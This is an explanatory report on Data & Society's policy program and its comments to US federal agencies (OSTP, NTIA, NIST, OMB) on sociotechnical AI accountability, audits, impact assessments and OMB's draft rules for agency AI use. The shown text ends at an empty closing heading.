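# Data &amp; Society's policy program and US federal AI governance

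## What is Data &amp; Society's policy program, and what does it mean by "sociotechnical"?

Data & Society is an independent, nonprofit research institute in New York. Its researchers study how data-centric technology and artificial intelligence (AI) affect the people who live and work with them. Most of the researchers trained in science and technology studies, which examines how technologies develop inside a society. A policy team takes their research to government by answering federal agencies' requests for advice, publishing briefs, writing op-eds and talking to officials.

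The team's main claim is that officials cannot govern an AI system by inspecting the software alone, because the results also depend on the people, organisations and rules around it. It calls its approach "sociotechnical", meaning that it treats the technology and its surroundings as a single system.

### The people

The researcher danah boyd launched the institute in 2014. Janet Haven joined in 2016 and became executive director in September 2017, after more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations, a large grantmaker. Haven said in an interview with ACM (2023), the association of computing professionals, that she had wanted to connect the institute's social science to policy debates because the people who live with a technology rarely inform the policies that govern it.

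Brian J. Chen, a lawyer who came to AI from work on policing and labor, has led the policy team since February 2023. At the Policing Project, a program at New York University's law school, he was on the team monitoring a federal consent decree (a court-enforced reform agreement) over Cleveland's police, and he worked to give residents a say in the rules on force and searches. He also led the project's programs on community oversight of police technology, according to Data & Society's biography. He then ran campaigns for app-based workers at the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. When Data & Society (2023) announced his appointment, it gave him the job of making sociotechnical research "a tool for policy change". Both earlier jobs involved giving people some control over an institution with power over them, a concern that recurs in his writing on AI.

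The leadership has been stable. A July 2026 notice from the University of Washington's information school (UW iSchool, 2026) names Haven as executive director. Data & Society's staff page, which includes work from 2026, lists Chen as policy director. Serena Oduro, who was already on the team when Chen arrived, is now policy manager and leads the organization's work with the states. In *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, boyd told Hendrix (2026) that she is a professor of communication at Cornell.

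Data & Society's interests have widened, though. In October 2026, it and the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, named three policy residents who will study how government should shape investment in generative AI (Roosevelt Institute, 2026).

### Four agencies and the weight of a comment

The team directed most of its federal work to four bodies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. In October 2022 it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of five principles for automated systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, including an AI Risk Management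 Framework. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how agencies spend money and operate. It is the only one of the four that can tell other agencies how to use AI, and its memoranda do not directly bind private companies.

When one of these bodies wants outside advice, it publishes a request for comment or a request for information, usually in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice lists questions and a deadline. Anyone may reply, and the agency normally posts the replies online. The agency then writes its report or guidance, and may or may not use the advice.

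A comment's legal weight depends on the kind of notice it answers. An agency making a binding regulation must consider the comments it receives, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency left a serious objection unanswered. An agency that issues a request for information has no such duty. The team's comments to OSTP, NTIA, NIST and OMB all answered notices without that duty, so they could work only by persuading the staff who read them or giving those staff language they could use. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the US invited comment on AI, and concluded that much of what citizens said did not make it into policy. A professional policy team presumably does better than a member of the public, but filing a comment is poor evidence of influence.

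Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) lists briefs, op-eds and public events alongside these comments as the team's output. Researchers often sign the comments with policy staff, and the comments draw on the researchers' fieldwork. In February 2024, for instance, Data & Society (2024) urged NIST to apply existing sociotechnical research to its guidance on generative AI. Research can also reach an agency without a comment. Haven told ACM that the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organise, had cited the institute's work as foundational in a November 2022 memo on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and monitor workers.

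Data & Society's Haven also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the executive branch, from 2022 to 2025 and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety. The committee's first-year report, in 2023, recommended that the government commit itself to sociotechnical research. Haven was pleased with that recommendation but unhappy with much else. Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) wrote a separate statement, *Member Perspective*, that called the report's references to the Blueprint insufficient. They asked the committee to base its work on a framework of rights and criticised its inattention to AI in the criminal legal system.

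The institute hired Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, after she had worked on the Blueprint at OSTP. She then co-wrote two documents advising the government on how to apply the Blueprint's principles: the institute's response to OMB's draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI and its comment on OSTP's national AI priorities.

### A coal mine

By 2024 the word "sociotechnical" appeared in NIST's framework, in a British government description of its AI Safety Institute and on AI companies' blogs, often without a definition. In May of that year, Chen and Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, defined the sociotechnical perspective in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* as viewing society and technology together as one coherent system.

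Almost everyone agrees that technology affects society. Chen and Metcalf make a more specific claim, objecting to the view that the two are separate and only occasionally interact. They argue that explaining why a system succeeded or failed requires looking at what happens between the machine and the people using it. They do not want to replace technical analysis, which is still needed to determine whether the code works and whether the system meets its specification.

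Their main example is the case that produced the word "sociotechnical". After the Second World War, a group of British sociologists who had worked for the military founded the Tavistock Institute. One of their first clients owned a large coal mine and was struggling to introduce new machinery that could shave huge faces of coal off the mine wall. The machinery should have raised output per worker a lot, but the workers grew unhappy and slowed down, and the gains disappeared.

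The researchers watched and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each worked their own small tunnels and been paid by weight. The work was dangerous drudgery, but each team could see from the weight straight away how well it had done, take pride in the result, and compete with other teams. The new machines needed many men at once, so the mine began measuring everyone's productivity together. As a result, the miners lost their skilled roles in the teams and the social order that came with those roles, which had also shaped their lives outside the mine.

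The machine could cut coal and the miners knew how to mine, but the combination failed. The Tavistock researchers concluded that the owner could restore efficiency only by understanding the machinery and the miners' social structure as a single unit, which they named a "socio-technical system".

This explains the idea very well but is weaker as evidence. Chen and Metcalf write that the concept helped repair some of the harm, but they give no output figures and do not describe what the owner changed.

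The Tavistock researchers' funding also matters, because they worked for the owner, who wanted coal. Management theorists took up the concept next, to fit software to workplaces, and researchers in human-computer interaction used it to study how users adapt products to their own needs. Scholars of science and technology studies adopted it somewhat later, with other interests. Wiebe Bijker used it to ask why some early bicycle designs survived and others did not, and found that ideas about how women and young men should behave had a surprisingly large influence. Data & Society's researchers mostly belong to this last tradition. A Tavistock consultant would have recognised the first two questions that Chen and Metcalf put to policymakers, but might have lost his client by asking the third.

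### Three questions for policymakers

*What are the systems around the technology?* The example is SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to help clinicians spot sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Researchers who studied it for the institute found that it initially disrupted the hospital by altering workflows and cutting across hierarchies and unspoken rules. It became effective because staff adapted to it, work that the researchers called "repair". The designers had modelled physicians' diagnostic authority but had not considered that nurses and medical technicians would do most of the work of operating the program and interpreting its output. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed these problems or how staff adapted.

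*Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, a companion sheet by Chen and Metcalf, recommends pairing audits of technical effectiveness with continuing evaluation of a system in use, including its effects on people, communities and environments. Chen and Metcalf also want public money for research on AI's social and economic effects, and an "AI workforce" that includes people trained to study social dynamics.

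*What is the problem this technology can actually solve?* The example here is Electronic Visit Verification, an app that tracks home health aides' locations and makes them log their activities. Congress required it for Medicaid-funded care in 2016. Vendors promised less idle time, and many federal policymakers hoped it would cut fraud. Under the law, the system was supposed to be minimally burdensome, but federal guidance was scant and the states' versions were intrusive. The app suited a centrally managed workforce, but many aides work in programs that patients direct, and much of their work can't be divided into discrete tasks. Aides felt watched and in some cases treated as criminals, and Chen and Metcalf think the app made care worse. Better software might have fixed some of this, but they think legislators should first have asked whether surveillance was a sensible answer to the problems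 of American home care.

The recommendations under this heading are the most drastic of the set. Agencies should stop using AI that fails to show real-world effectiveness. Government should prohibit AI altogether, "regardless of technical accuracy", where the stakes are too high, such as in decisions on public benefits and the criminal legal system. People should be able to appeal to a human when a system fails.

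*What power inequalities are at play?* To stop its language model GPT-3 from producing toxic text, OpenAI needed a tool that could recognise such text. It hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and racist hatred to train the tool. The product became safer for its users because people with much less bargaining power were exposed to this material instead. Chen and Metcalf argue that a policy focused only on training data will overlook the burden on the workers who clean it up, though they do not argue against the cleaning itself.

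They recommend giving workers more say over technology in their workplaces, including by taking action against employers who unlawfully obstruct organizing. They also recommend limiting data collection and making transparency mandatory. It is unclear whether any of this would have reached the workers in Kenya, who were labeling data for a foreign company under another country's labor law.

The three cases show that the questions can turn up things a technical test would miss, but not how often that happens, because the cases aren't a random sample. Two of them, the hospital and the home health aides, come from the institute's own research. The home-care app is a tracking and logging tool, and Chen and Metcalf don't describe it as using machine learning.

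Two weeks later, Chen (2024), in *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, applied the approach to the "roadmap" for AI legislation that a bipartisan group of senators had just released. The senators wanted a risk regime based on capabilities, with attention to specifications such as the amount of computation or the number of model parameters. Chen found nothing strictly objectionable in their proposals, but complained that they overlooked how ordinary technology can do the same harm as the most advanced kind, depending on where an employer or agency uses it. He also noted that the senators promised better health care through AI but paid very little attention to health care workers. The argument works well for harms that depend on where a system is deployed. It is weaker against someone who mainly worries about what the most capable systems might do anywhere, since capability is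 a reasonable starting point for that worry.

### Whose expertise?

In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, published the same month as the explainer, Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue that government needs experts from the humanities and social sciences to carry out this approach. They cite research on two autonomous vehicles that crashed during public testing. According to that research, both vehicles had appropriate technical safety features, and the crashes happened because the human operators used them rarely or hesitantly. Oduro and Kneese also point to the long history of housing audits in which researchers and community organisations, with federal support, exposed discrimination against Black buyers and tenants. Many housing approvals now involve algorithms, and they think similar methods should be used to test them.

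They ask three things of the federal government. It should hire social scientists and humanists in its AI recruitment drive, including for some posts that don't also require technical skills. It should require vendors to show they have done a sociotechnical evaluation before an agency buys from them. The bodies that write AI standards, including NIST, should include the social sciences and humanities alongside technical disciplines.

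The brief cites the first-year report of the federal advisory committee for its definition of sociotechnical research and for the claim that systems which perform as designed may still fail in use. The committee's endorsement is valuable, but it is not independent of the institute because Haven sat on the committee, and this weakens the brief a little.

In June 2024, Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued nearly the reverse in *Position*. They surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found large gaps between what governments wanted to do about AI and the technical tools available to do it. In their view, the shortage is of technical research and talent. Both shortages can be real, but an agency with only a few posts to fill still has to choose which to address. Six months before the paper came out, Haven had told ACM that technical and industry people were already overrepresented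 in federal policymaking.

### Is the word any use?

Chen and Metcalf acknowledge complaints about their own term, "sociotechnical." The Blueprint, which they admire, does not define it. Others define it as the interaction between technology and society, which they call accurate but banal. Some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's job, which is nearly the opposite of what it meant at Tavistock. Its vagueness also makes it easy to attack for people who regard any concern about discrimination as hostile to innovation and who see a political program behind the academic label.

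There is some evidence that "sociotechnical" is used loosely. For *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) searched three academic databases in October 2024 for work on sociotechnical AI and found 1,525 articles. From their reading so far, they describe three ways of using the idea. Some authors use it to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant; a typical example would be a checklist of social factors at the end of a project. Others try to build it into practice, for example through audits that take account of context. A third group uses it to criticise the assumptions and economics of the AI industry, at some risk of never reaching a workable alternative. The paper calls the terminology "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". These results are preliminary because the team was still screening the articles. The study supports the claim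 that usage has fragmented, but it gives no count of how many articles fall into each group and doesn't show how much of the usage is empty.

Chen and Metcalf reply that the word names an empirical method of observing how a technology operates in its wider context. They write that it does not mean "messy", "ethical" or "woke". In their view, the method matters for policy because it widens responsibility. If outcomes come from the whole system, a developer cannot claim that its duties end when the product ships, and the organisations that deploy the product and the officials who regulate it must also answer for the results.

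The reply seems right about the method but less convincing about the recommendations. People of any politics can observe who does the work around a sepsis alert in a hospital, and their conclusions can be shown to be wrong. A ban on AI in benefits decisions regardless of its accuracy is different, because it excludes evidence about accuracy in advance. It rests on a view of what the state owes to people whose income it controls. That view may well be correct, but someone could accept everything in the coal-mine story and still reject the ban. The argument about responsibility is also incomplete. Showing that many parties contributed to a failure does not settle which of them should answer for it, and a developer could easily cite the nurses' role as a reason to blame the hospital.

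Political objections to this kind of language arose before "sociotechnical" had a better definition. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, in 2025 NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The quoted terms are related to "sociotechnical" but do not include it.

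### The trouble with translation

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025) argues that researchers who want to influence policy need to do more than "translate" their findings into simpler language for officials, as they are constantly told to do. It puts more weight on building relationships and learning to work on the uneven ground where academics, officials and practitioners meet. It also points academics to existing government mechanisms for bringing researchers into policymaking, which many may not know about. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society (Erie Meyer is at Georgetown), and one of the two case studies is a program the institute leads, so the article is best read as practitioners reflecting on their own work.

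The other case study is the consortium that NIST formed in late 2023 around its US AI Safety Institute. NIST opened it to any organisation interested in AI safety that could contribute, and more than 280 joined. In the Tech Policy Press op-ed *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, Oduro wrote that NIST had meant the consortium to be interdisciplinary but that industry's dominance had a chilling effect.

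The consortium's later history shows a limit of the relationship strategy, which depends on the agency's interest in the subject. A new administration can change that interest quickly. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that by May 2026 NIST had renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST expects much of the earlier work to continue.

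The institute's own program is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and officials from federal, state and local government. It works closely with the policy team and supports governors' offices, legislators and the staff of state attorneys general. Its events are private because, according to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* page, officials who have to represent their institution speak from talking points and share less. The reasoning is plausible, but privacy makes this channel much harder to assess than the comments, since outsiders can compare a comment's requests with what the agency later published but can't do the same for a private conversation.

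## What did it ask for in AI accountability rules and standards?

Between 2022 and early 2024, the institute urged several agencies, in much the same terms, to have companies and government bodies publicly document their AI systems, study how those systems affect people, and be held accountable for harm. The White House had published principles for this in October 2022, but with no way to enforce them.

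### The Blueprint

The White House OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective. They should not discriminate. People should have a say over how others use their data. They should know when an automated system is in use and why it produced its result. They should also be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can correct a mistake. The principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect someone's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, however simple the software.

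According to a disclaimer near the front, the document is not US government policy, and its principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement.

Haven (2022) published *How to Read the White House's Blueprint* on the day the Blueprint came out. She discussed its description of itself as a "national values statement" that could guide policy. She liked that it treated AI as a civil rights issue and protected communities as well as individuals. She also distinguished transparency, which means people can find out when and how someone used a system, from accountability, which means they can seek redress and get the system changed. This distinction recurs in the institute's later comments. She noted that the Blueprint cites the institute's work on algorithmic impact assessments.

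Some critics complained that the Blueprint could not be enforced. In *AI Bill of Rights*, an op-ed from the same month, Haven replied that they had missed a large shift in official thinking, away from letting industry police itself. She added that many articles of the original Bill of Rights were not enforceable when first drafted either. The comparison is generous, because those articles went on to Congress and the states for ratification and a white paper has no such next step. Haven also criticized the Blueprint for "notable voids" on law enforcement and defense, and for giving no specific direction to protect workers, particularly those in low-wage jobs managed by software. Her point about workers is a little harsh, since the Blueprint does oppose continuous surveillance at work where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities.

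In July 2023, Data & Society asked the White House to put the principles into practice. Its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (Chen, Friedler and Oduro, 2023) asked that every federal agency apply them through OMB's forthcoming guidance, with no exception for law enforcement. It also called for bans where the harm was too great, such as on police use of software that claims to detect emotions.

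### Three ways to check a hiring system

The institute had set out its ideas on accountability in more detail a month earlier. NTIA had published 34 questions about how to hold the companies that build and use AI responsible for its effects. Oduro, Metcalf and their colleague Ranjit Singh replied on June 12 with Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023). They began by separating three practices:

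- An audit is a study of whether a system functions as it should, judged by the developer's claims, an independent standard, a contract or a researcher's criteria.
- An impact assessment is a study of what the system does to the people, communities or environment around it.
- A certification is a statement by an independent body that the process of developing or deploying a system met criteria the body has published.

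A retail chain might buy software to score job applicants. The vendor claims that the scores predict who will stay for a year, and that men and women pass at similar rates. An auditor could test both claims on past applications and find them true, but might never notice that the software marks down anyone with a gap in their employment. In this example, such people do leave sooner, so the prediction is accurate, but the chain is turning away applicants who have been ill or have cared for a parent. The test also wouldn't show that recruiters had stopped reading the rejected applications.

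Someone conducting an impact assessment would interview applicants and recruiters, and could find both problems. They could also ask whether the chain should score people at all. But interviews are a poor way to catch a software fault, such as giving the same résumé a lower score in a different file format.

A certificate would help the chain choose between vendors, and vendors would know in advance how to earn one. But it would cover only the published criteria, and the chain could still set the pass mark so high that a certified product shut out half the town.

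The distinction is useful and explains why the institute objects when a government requires only audits. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf go too far in writing that audits will always be a largely technical exercise. The housing audits that Oduro praised a year later, which long predate the algorithms, are a counterexample.

### An agency, a public record and a warning about capture

Data & Society wanted developers to document the expected effects of their systems and send the documentation, or a summary, to a federal agency. The agency would require developers to consult people their systems might affect and to address harms that a change in design or deployment could reduce. It would also publish parts of the documentation.

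The argument for requiring publication is that companies will otherwise withhold assessments that make them look bad. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf took environmental law as their model because it requires both a public impact statement and a public comment period. Critics also worry that privacy impact assessments, which can take place at any point before launch, may come too late to change the design.

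The case for redress is based on the difficulty of proving harm in court. Trade secret law protects the software, people tend to trust automated results, and someone who has lost a benefit or been stopped by the police may not know that an algorithm was involved. A public record would give that person information they could use to seek redress.

The comment also warns that even a formally independent assessor may be lenient because it depends on a good reputation with the industry, or with regulators friendly to the industry. The three suggested paying for assessments in some other way, such as by pooling resources. They saw a similar danger for the agency itself, which will come to rely on developers to define and measure the harm if it deals only with them. This is the best argument for compulsory consultation, because consultation gives the regulator a second source of information.

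The plan doesn't specify who would fund the assessors or how much consultation is enough. It starts from the existing rules in each sector, such as health care or finance, rather than ranking technologies by risk. The events that could trigger an assessment include a company's internal evaluation of a model and the model's integration into a product, which, taken literally, would cover a very large number of systems.

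### The business reply

Many companies and trade groups told NTIA that voluntary measures would be enough. NTIA's final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), records their arguments alongside those of advocates. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, favored voluntary commitments. It put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and was among several groups that considered companies' internal assessments more mature than outside ones. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, preferred industry standards and "individual empowerment" to regulation. Engine, which speaks for startups, warned that a licensing system would protect large companies from competition.

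The Certification Working Group replied that audits cost little compared with the overall expense of developing AI. Both sides could be right, since a fee that is trivial for OpenAI could put a small vendor of hiring software out of business.

BSA, a software trade association, supported compulsory impact assessments for both developers and deployers but opposed making companies publish them. It argued that staff who know outsiders will read an assessment have a reason to look less hard and will find fewer problems. This objection is plausible and harder to answer, and it concerns a central part of the institute's plan. One answer would be to give the regulator the full assessment and the public a summary, which the institute's comment seems to allow. That would reduce the incentive to overlook problems but not remove it, because companies fear the regulator more than any other reader.

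The institute and the Chamber did agree that there should be a federal privacy law. More than 90% of the organizations that commented called data protection important to accountable AI.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published its report in March 2024, after receiving more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organizations. Goodman, the report's principal author, made eight recommendations, which compare with the institute's requests as follows.

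| The institute's request, June 2023 | NTIA's recommendation, March 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Compulsory public documentation | Better standard disclosures, "in some cases to the public"; a law could speed this up but is not necessary |
| A federal agency that receives assessments | More federal capacity, in existing or new bodies, including registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits |
| Compulsory consultation of affected people | No such duty on developers |
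| Redress for harm | Agencies should work out how liability rules apply to AI and whether to supplement them |
| Safeguards against captured assessors | Guidelines for audits, certification standards for auditors, and support for independent evaluation |
| Money for sociotechnical research | Research on testing and evaluation, and federal staff with sociotechnical expertise |

The recommendation that drew the most attention was for agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems, as needed. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, compared these evaluations to financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). He told reporters that "high risk" would mean different things in different sectors, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024).

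NTIA endorsed mandatory requirements, which the Chamber had opposed, but mainly for audits. Goodman groups impact assessments with companies' self-assessments of their own systems, whereas the institute wanted them to be a public process in which affected people take part. But NTIA's idea of an audit is much broader than the institute's, and its list of things an auditor should check includes whether the company sought and used the views of workers, consumers and communities. The audits NTIA proposed would therefore cover some of what the institute wanted from impact assessments, but as something for an auditor to check and not as a right of the people affected.

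The report cites the institute's comment in at least nine footnotes and uses its definition of certification word for word in the main text. It also cites the comment on the danger that auditors will serve whoever pays them. This shows that NTIA's staff read the comment and found it useful, but it is weaker evidence that the comment changed their minds. They cited dozens of other organizations, often in the same footnotes, and Goodman had already coined the term "audit-washing" in a 2023 article with Julia Trehu to describe the use of weak audits to make a system look better than it is. In any case, requiring an audit was up to other agencies, some of which might have needed new powers from Congress.

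### Benchmarks, red teams and access

NIST was meanwhile preparing a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. On February 2, 2024, Oduro, Metcalf, Singh and two other researchers sent it seven recommendations in Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024). They asked NIST to keep the framework's sociotechnical focus, define harm broadly, involve many professions, and use existing assessment methods, such as model cards (short documents on how a model was built and what it is for). They also wanted its guidance on audits to deal with relations between the parties, and its standards for red-teaming to reflect the limits of the practice. Finally, they asked NIST to work with other countries on standards, partly because models perform worse in languages with little online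 text.

The group was skeptical of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, for three reasons. A general test may not measure what matters for a specialized job. A good score shows that one system beats another on the test, but is little evidence of whether either suits its purpose, "which is where harm actually happens". And if regulators require a certain score to enter a market, companies will aim for the score. The group also pointed to harmful material in well-known datasets, including NIST's own face recognition test, which contained mugshots of minors accused of crimes.

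That last example also counts against the group's argument. As Goodman notes, NIST's face recognition tests showed that accuracy differed by race and gender across many companies' algorithms, so a benchmark produced some of the best evidence of the kind of discrimination the group cares about. The group draws a narrower and more sensible conclusion elsewhere in the comment, that NIST should not make benchmarks the core of accountability.

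They took a similar view of red-teaming, a practice from cybersecurity in which testers try to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. They drew on *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 brief that Friedler, Chen and three colleagues wrote for the institute. According to the brief, red-teaming works best when the testers know what sort of flaw they are looking for, when outside groups also get information and access, and when it is part of a wider assessment. The company must then set aside resources to fix what the testers find and, if the product is already in use, offer redress to anyone it has harmed. In the hiring example, a red team could try to make the software reject a qualified woman, but it would be much less likely to discover what the recruiters were doing.

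In the most original part of its comment, Data & Society argued that the main obstacles to auditing are often economic and organizational. Suppose the retail chain hires an independent auditor. The chain is the customer, but the vendor controls the model and the data. Contracts rarely require vendors to give auditors access, and regulation doesn't either, so the auditor has to negotiate for access with the company it is examining. NIST cannot rewrite contracts or demand access, so the group asked it to publish templates for these relationships, hoping they would change what everyone involved expects.

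This seems right about ordinary commercial software. The group also said it suspected that practice would resolve the technical limits on explaining and interpreting models, but it offered no evidence. The survey by Reuel and colleagues, published four months later, suggests otherwise. GovAI, a research group, had told NTIA that only a few people and organizations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models, a shortage that access would not have fixed.

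NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks, including harmful bias, false output and help with chemical or biological weapons. Its approach to testing is close to what the institute had asked for. It warns that tests before release may not match the conditions of use, and it puts red-teaming alongside field testing and public participation. But the profile is voluntary, so it gives auditors no right of access. NIST's priorities have also shifted since then, as the 2026 change to its consortium showed.

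### The dispute over "AI safety"

By the time Data & Society commented to NIST, "AI safety" had become an official term in Washington, and for many people it mainly meant preventing catastrophe. The institute objects partly to the idea of risk. In its comment to OSTP, Chen, Friedler and Oduro wrote that some harms are close to certain. Large models use a lot of energy and depend on badly paid data workers, and no safety test will change either fact. They argued that a policy of reducing risk at the margins leaves companies to decide what to build. The NIST comment adds that harm depends on where and how people apply a system, so a model's general abilities are the wrong place to start.

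People who worry most about catastrophe start from those abilities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposed to NTIA that developers of powerful systems should need certification in information security, safety culture and technical safety before release. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licenses for the most capable models. Given Engine's point about moats, support from two leading developers is a reason for some suspicion, but it doesn't make the argument for licensing wrong.

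The best reply to the institute came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was testing models for dangerous abilities. Goodman quotes its view that it is "insufficient" to test a model only under the terms of its intended deployment. Someone who steals a model will ignore those terms, so auditors need as much access as the thief would have. This is a serious problem for an approach built on context, because an impact assessment begins with a known use and a group of people to consult. If the danger is that a stranger will use a model to make a weapon, there is no group to consult beforehand, and redress afterwards does little for people who have been killed. The reply is stronger now because models have become far more capable since 2023.

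The institute's comment to NIST concedes that generative models, unlike earlier systems, are not tied to a fixed set of uses and users, and that older methods of cataloging harm case by case no longer fit. It proposes wider participation and continuous evaluation. Members of the public can find many faults by typing prompts, but they can't judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. Judging that requires specialists and a test of the model's abilities before release.

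The reply doesn't address the harms that the institute describes, which happen with weak models as well as strong ones. NTIA declined to choose, concluding in *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) that obligations should be proportionate to both a system's risks and its capabilities. The two camps also want some of the same things, above all outside access to models and auditors independent of the companies they audit. They compete mostly for officials' attention and for the few people who can do the work.

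## What did it want from the 2023 executive order and OMB's rules, and what did it get?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In it, he required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, asked the Labor Department for principles on AI at work, and began a drive to recruit AI staff. Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. He also directed OMB to "issue guidance to agencies" on using AI and managing its risks, according to Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements*.

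The order did not ban any use of AI, not even emotion detection by police, which the institute had asked the White House in July to ban. Friedler and Chen did approve of the order's language on equity, but later complained that OMB's draft section on buying AI fell short of it.

OMB's guidance mattered more to Data & Society because it would bind agencies and so could stop a prison or a benefits office from using a bad tool.

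### How the draft worked

Two days after the order, OMB's director published a draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023). An agency would first decide whether a system counted as AI, and then whether its output served as a basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights, opportunities or access to services. If so, the system would be "rights-impacting". There was a parallel category for safety. The draft also listed uses that agencies would have to presume were rights-impacting, from tenant screening to predicting crime.

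For all of these, minimum practices required the agency to assess the system's impact, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for disparities between demographic groups, consult the people affected, notify them of adverse decisions and let them appeal to a human. An agency that had not done this by August 1, 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it had an extension or a waiver. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or hinder critical operations. National security systems were exempt.

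### What Friedler and Chen asked for

Friedler and Chen replied on December 5 in Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023). They liked most of the draft, and a week later they called its procedures "both achievable and necessary" in a summary, *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum* (2023).

They most wanted OMB to keep the list of presumed uses and the rule against using a system that fails the minimum practices. The list saves time because an agency doesn't have to prove again that a kind of system can do harm. They attached published evidence of harm to almost every entry and suggested adding others, such as automated work scheduling and software that matches children with adoptive parents. They did not repeat the call for bans. Emotion detection was on Young's list, so agencies could use it if they followed the practices.

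Their requests for changes were more ambitious. The draft told agencies to consult affected groups "to the extent practicable", and Friedler and Chen wanted those words deleted because short-staffed agencies would decide that public meetings were not practicable. That seems likely, but deleting the words would not give agencies more staff, and might only produce the "rote motions" of consultation that Friedler and Chen also warned about.

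They wanted two new practices, both based on the Blueprint. One was data minimization, meaning that an agency collects only the data it strictly needs for a stated purpose and deletes it on schedule. The other was a duty to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision. Young had written that exact explanations are often not technically feasible. Friedler and Chen answered that lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, even if they use AI, and that free software can estimate how much each input contributed to a result. This is a good answer for simple models, but for complex ones the software gives only an estimate, which may not reflect how the model reached its result.

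Finally, they wanted the minimum practices written into vendor contracts and the conditions of federal grants. Grants matter because state and local governments run many federally funded programs.

### PATTERN

Data & Society's other requests are easiest to follow through one of its own examples, PATTERN, a tool the Justice Department developed to estimate how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend. A low score can help a prisoner win early release. Data & Society cites NPR reports from 2022 about flaws in the tool and the department's efforts to curb racial bias. The department's public inventory of its AI uses had only four entries, which included neither PATTERN nor the face recognition services that Congress's auditors had found the department using.

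PATTERN consists of regressions, which are statistical formulas that take their weights from data. Friedler and Chen suspected that some agencies thought such formulas too simple to count as AI. The draft's definition does include them, because it covers machine learning of any complexity and excludes only systems that follow human-written rules alone. But Young had offered this as context that "may assist" in reading the definition, so a reluctant agency could ignore it. Friedler and Chen wanted the context to be binding. Their explanation for the omission is plausible, since the department had already published two reviews of PATTERN and so was not hiding it.

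If PATTERN counts as AI, it would be presumed rights-impacting, because Young's list included "criminal recidivism prediction". The department would have to follow the minimum practices unless its chief AI officer determined that PATTERN was not rights-impacting. Nobody would first have to show that the tool had hurt someone. If the department's tests then showed that PATTERN overstated Black prisoners' risk of reoffending, the department would have to fix the disparity or, if it couldn't, stop using the tool.

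The officer might instead waive the tests, on the grounds that they would delay releases. Friedler and Chen proposed to prevent this by barring officials from waiving any of six practices: the impact assessment, real-world testing, ongoing monitoring, mitigation of new risks, the steps to ensure fairness, and monitoring for discrimination. The officer would have to give a separate justification for waiving any other practice. Oddly, consultation is not among the six, so the officer could still have waived the duty to consult prisoners, even with "to the extent practicable" removed.

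The draft required a plain-language entry for PATTERN in the public inventory, with some detail on its risks and how the department managed them. Friedler and Chen also wanted the entry to include results, such as how the tool performed for each demographic group, whom the department had consulted and what it had changed afterwards. A prisoner's lawyer could do much more with those than with a description. Friedler and Chen also asked that the public be told how many systems each agency had left out, and why.

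### What OMB changed

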